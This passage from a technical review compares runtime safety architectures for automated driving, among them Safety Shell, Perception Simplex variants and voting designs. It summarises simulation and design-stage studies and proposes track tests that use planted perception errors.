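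The simulated world models were also perfect apart from the planted defects, and their predictions were accurate up to three seconds ahead. This leaves out the small disagreements between real channels, which favours designs that compare many world models. But the team gave the simple safety channels the same perception as the full ones, which probably makes the basic checker look better than it would in practice. The designs also differ in cost, because a three-channel Safety Shell needs three complete driving systems, although the third one in the simulations was limited to 50 km/h.

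The Safety Shell study didn't test a two-out-of-three vote, so it can't be used to compare majority voting with the other patterns. With such a vote, the vehicle would have ignored the ghost pedestrian, which only one channel detected, and would presumably have crashed when two channels missed a real one. Drago's model includes majority voting but doesn't cover missed pedestrians.

The team set the risk threshold to match the experimenter's own sense of unreasonable risk, and wrote that extending the conclusions to all driving "would be a fallacy". The broad finding is still believable: after an alarm, a car that can switch to another full planner has more options than one that can only stop.

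### Newer tests

No published study appears to have tested the three patterns against each other on a real vehicle, and no independent group appears to have repeated the Safety Shell comparison. Newer studies either compare a design with its own parts or examine only one pattern.

In *Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving* (2024), the Safety Shell's developers moved the design to a more realistic simulator and reported a significant gain in both safety and availability over its individual channels. The results help check whether combining channels works, but the test did not include the rival designs from 2023.

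*Online Automotive Hazardous Scenario Identification* (Hanselaar, Venkatesha Prasad and Silvas, 2025), a follow-up with the same set-up, paired two learned driving systems, Transfuser and LAV, in the driving simulator CARLA. Software that compared the channels found 87% of the hazardous scenarios that a human operator identified. It traced 49 of 125 contributing problems to world models and 67 to planners. The study also found that the Transfuser channel did not detect pedestrians. But the operator judged 48% of the reported hazards unrealistic, which the paper attributes to LAV's overcautious world model. In the 2023 simulations, the only false hazards were the planted ghosts. A channel that reports so many false hazards would make an arbiter switch or brake far more often.

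Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, compare variants of parallel interruption. In the CARLA simulator, they placed an obstacle in the car's lane or the next one, and the learned system failed to detect it. They tested the learned system alone, with Perception Simplex, and with a version of Perception Simplex whose safety layer also uses the lane markings detected by the learned system. That layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The team reports that this makes the safety layer less conservative.

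The study also proves that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane markings are correct and their detection doesn't depend on the obstacle detector, or the reverse. If both lane and obstacle detection fail, the new version can be riskier than Perception Simplex, though never riskier than the learned system alone. The experiment included neither a blocking gate nor a vote, and all the obstacles were stationary.

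*CoSafe* (November 2026) also uses CARLA, to test runtime protection for several automated vehicles that share information, including the effects of delayed and lost messages. *HALO* (2025) provides real-vehicle evidence. It describes monitors for bad data, failed software modules and unsafe behaviour on a full-size autonomous racing car, and demonstrates them on recordings from the Indy Autonomous Challenge. It presents only one architecture, so it can't show whether another would have caught more problems.

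Other studies make the comparison at the design stage. Julitz and colleagues compare voting systems and find that a system needing any two working units out of four is considerably more reliable than one needing two out of three. *An architecture pattern for safety critical automated driving* proposes a general method for comparing patterns and describes an implementation of its own pattern for truck platooning.

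*SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) uses software to choose patterns, processors and schedules together. Across nine benchmark problems, every rule that fixed the pattern first either failed to produce a workable design or produced a more expensive one than the joint choice on at least one problem. One reason is that a checker protects against random hardware faults only if it runs on a different processor core from the component it checks. An extra core adds cost, and an extra check takes time. The cheapest suitable pattern can therefore depend on the computer in the car. The software doesn't calculate failure rates, so it can't rank the patterns by safety.

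Road tests are scarce partly because dangerous failures are rare. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, put the required rate at about one failure in 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours, more than any fleet can drive before production. Engineers could compare monitors in fewer hours by planting errors. They could fit one car with all three patterns, drive it on a test track, delete a dummy pedestrian from the main model's output, and record when the car brakes under each pattern. They could then repeat the runs with nonexistent pedestrians added to the output to measure needless stops.
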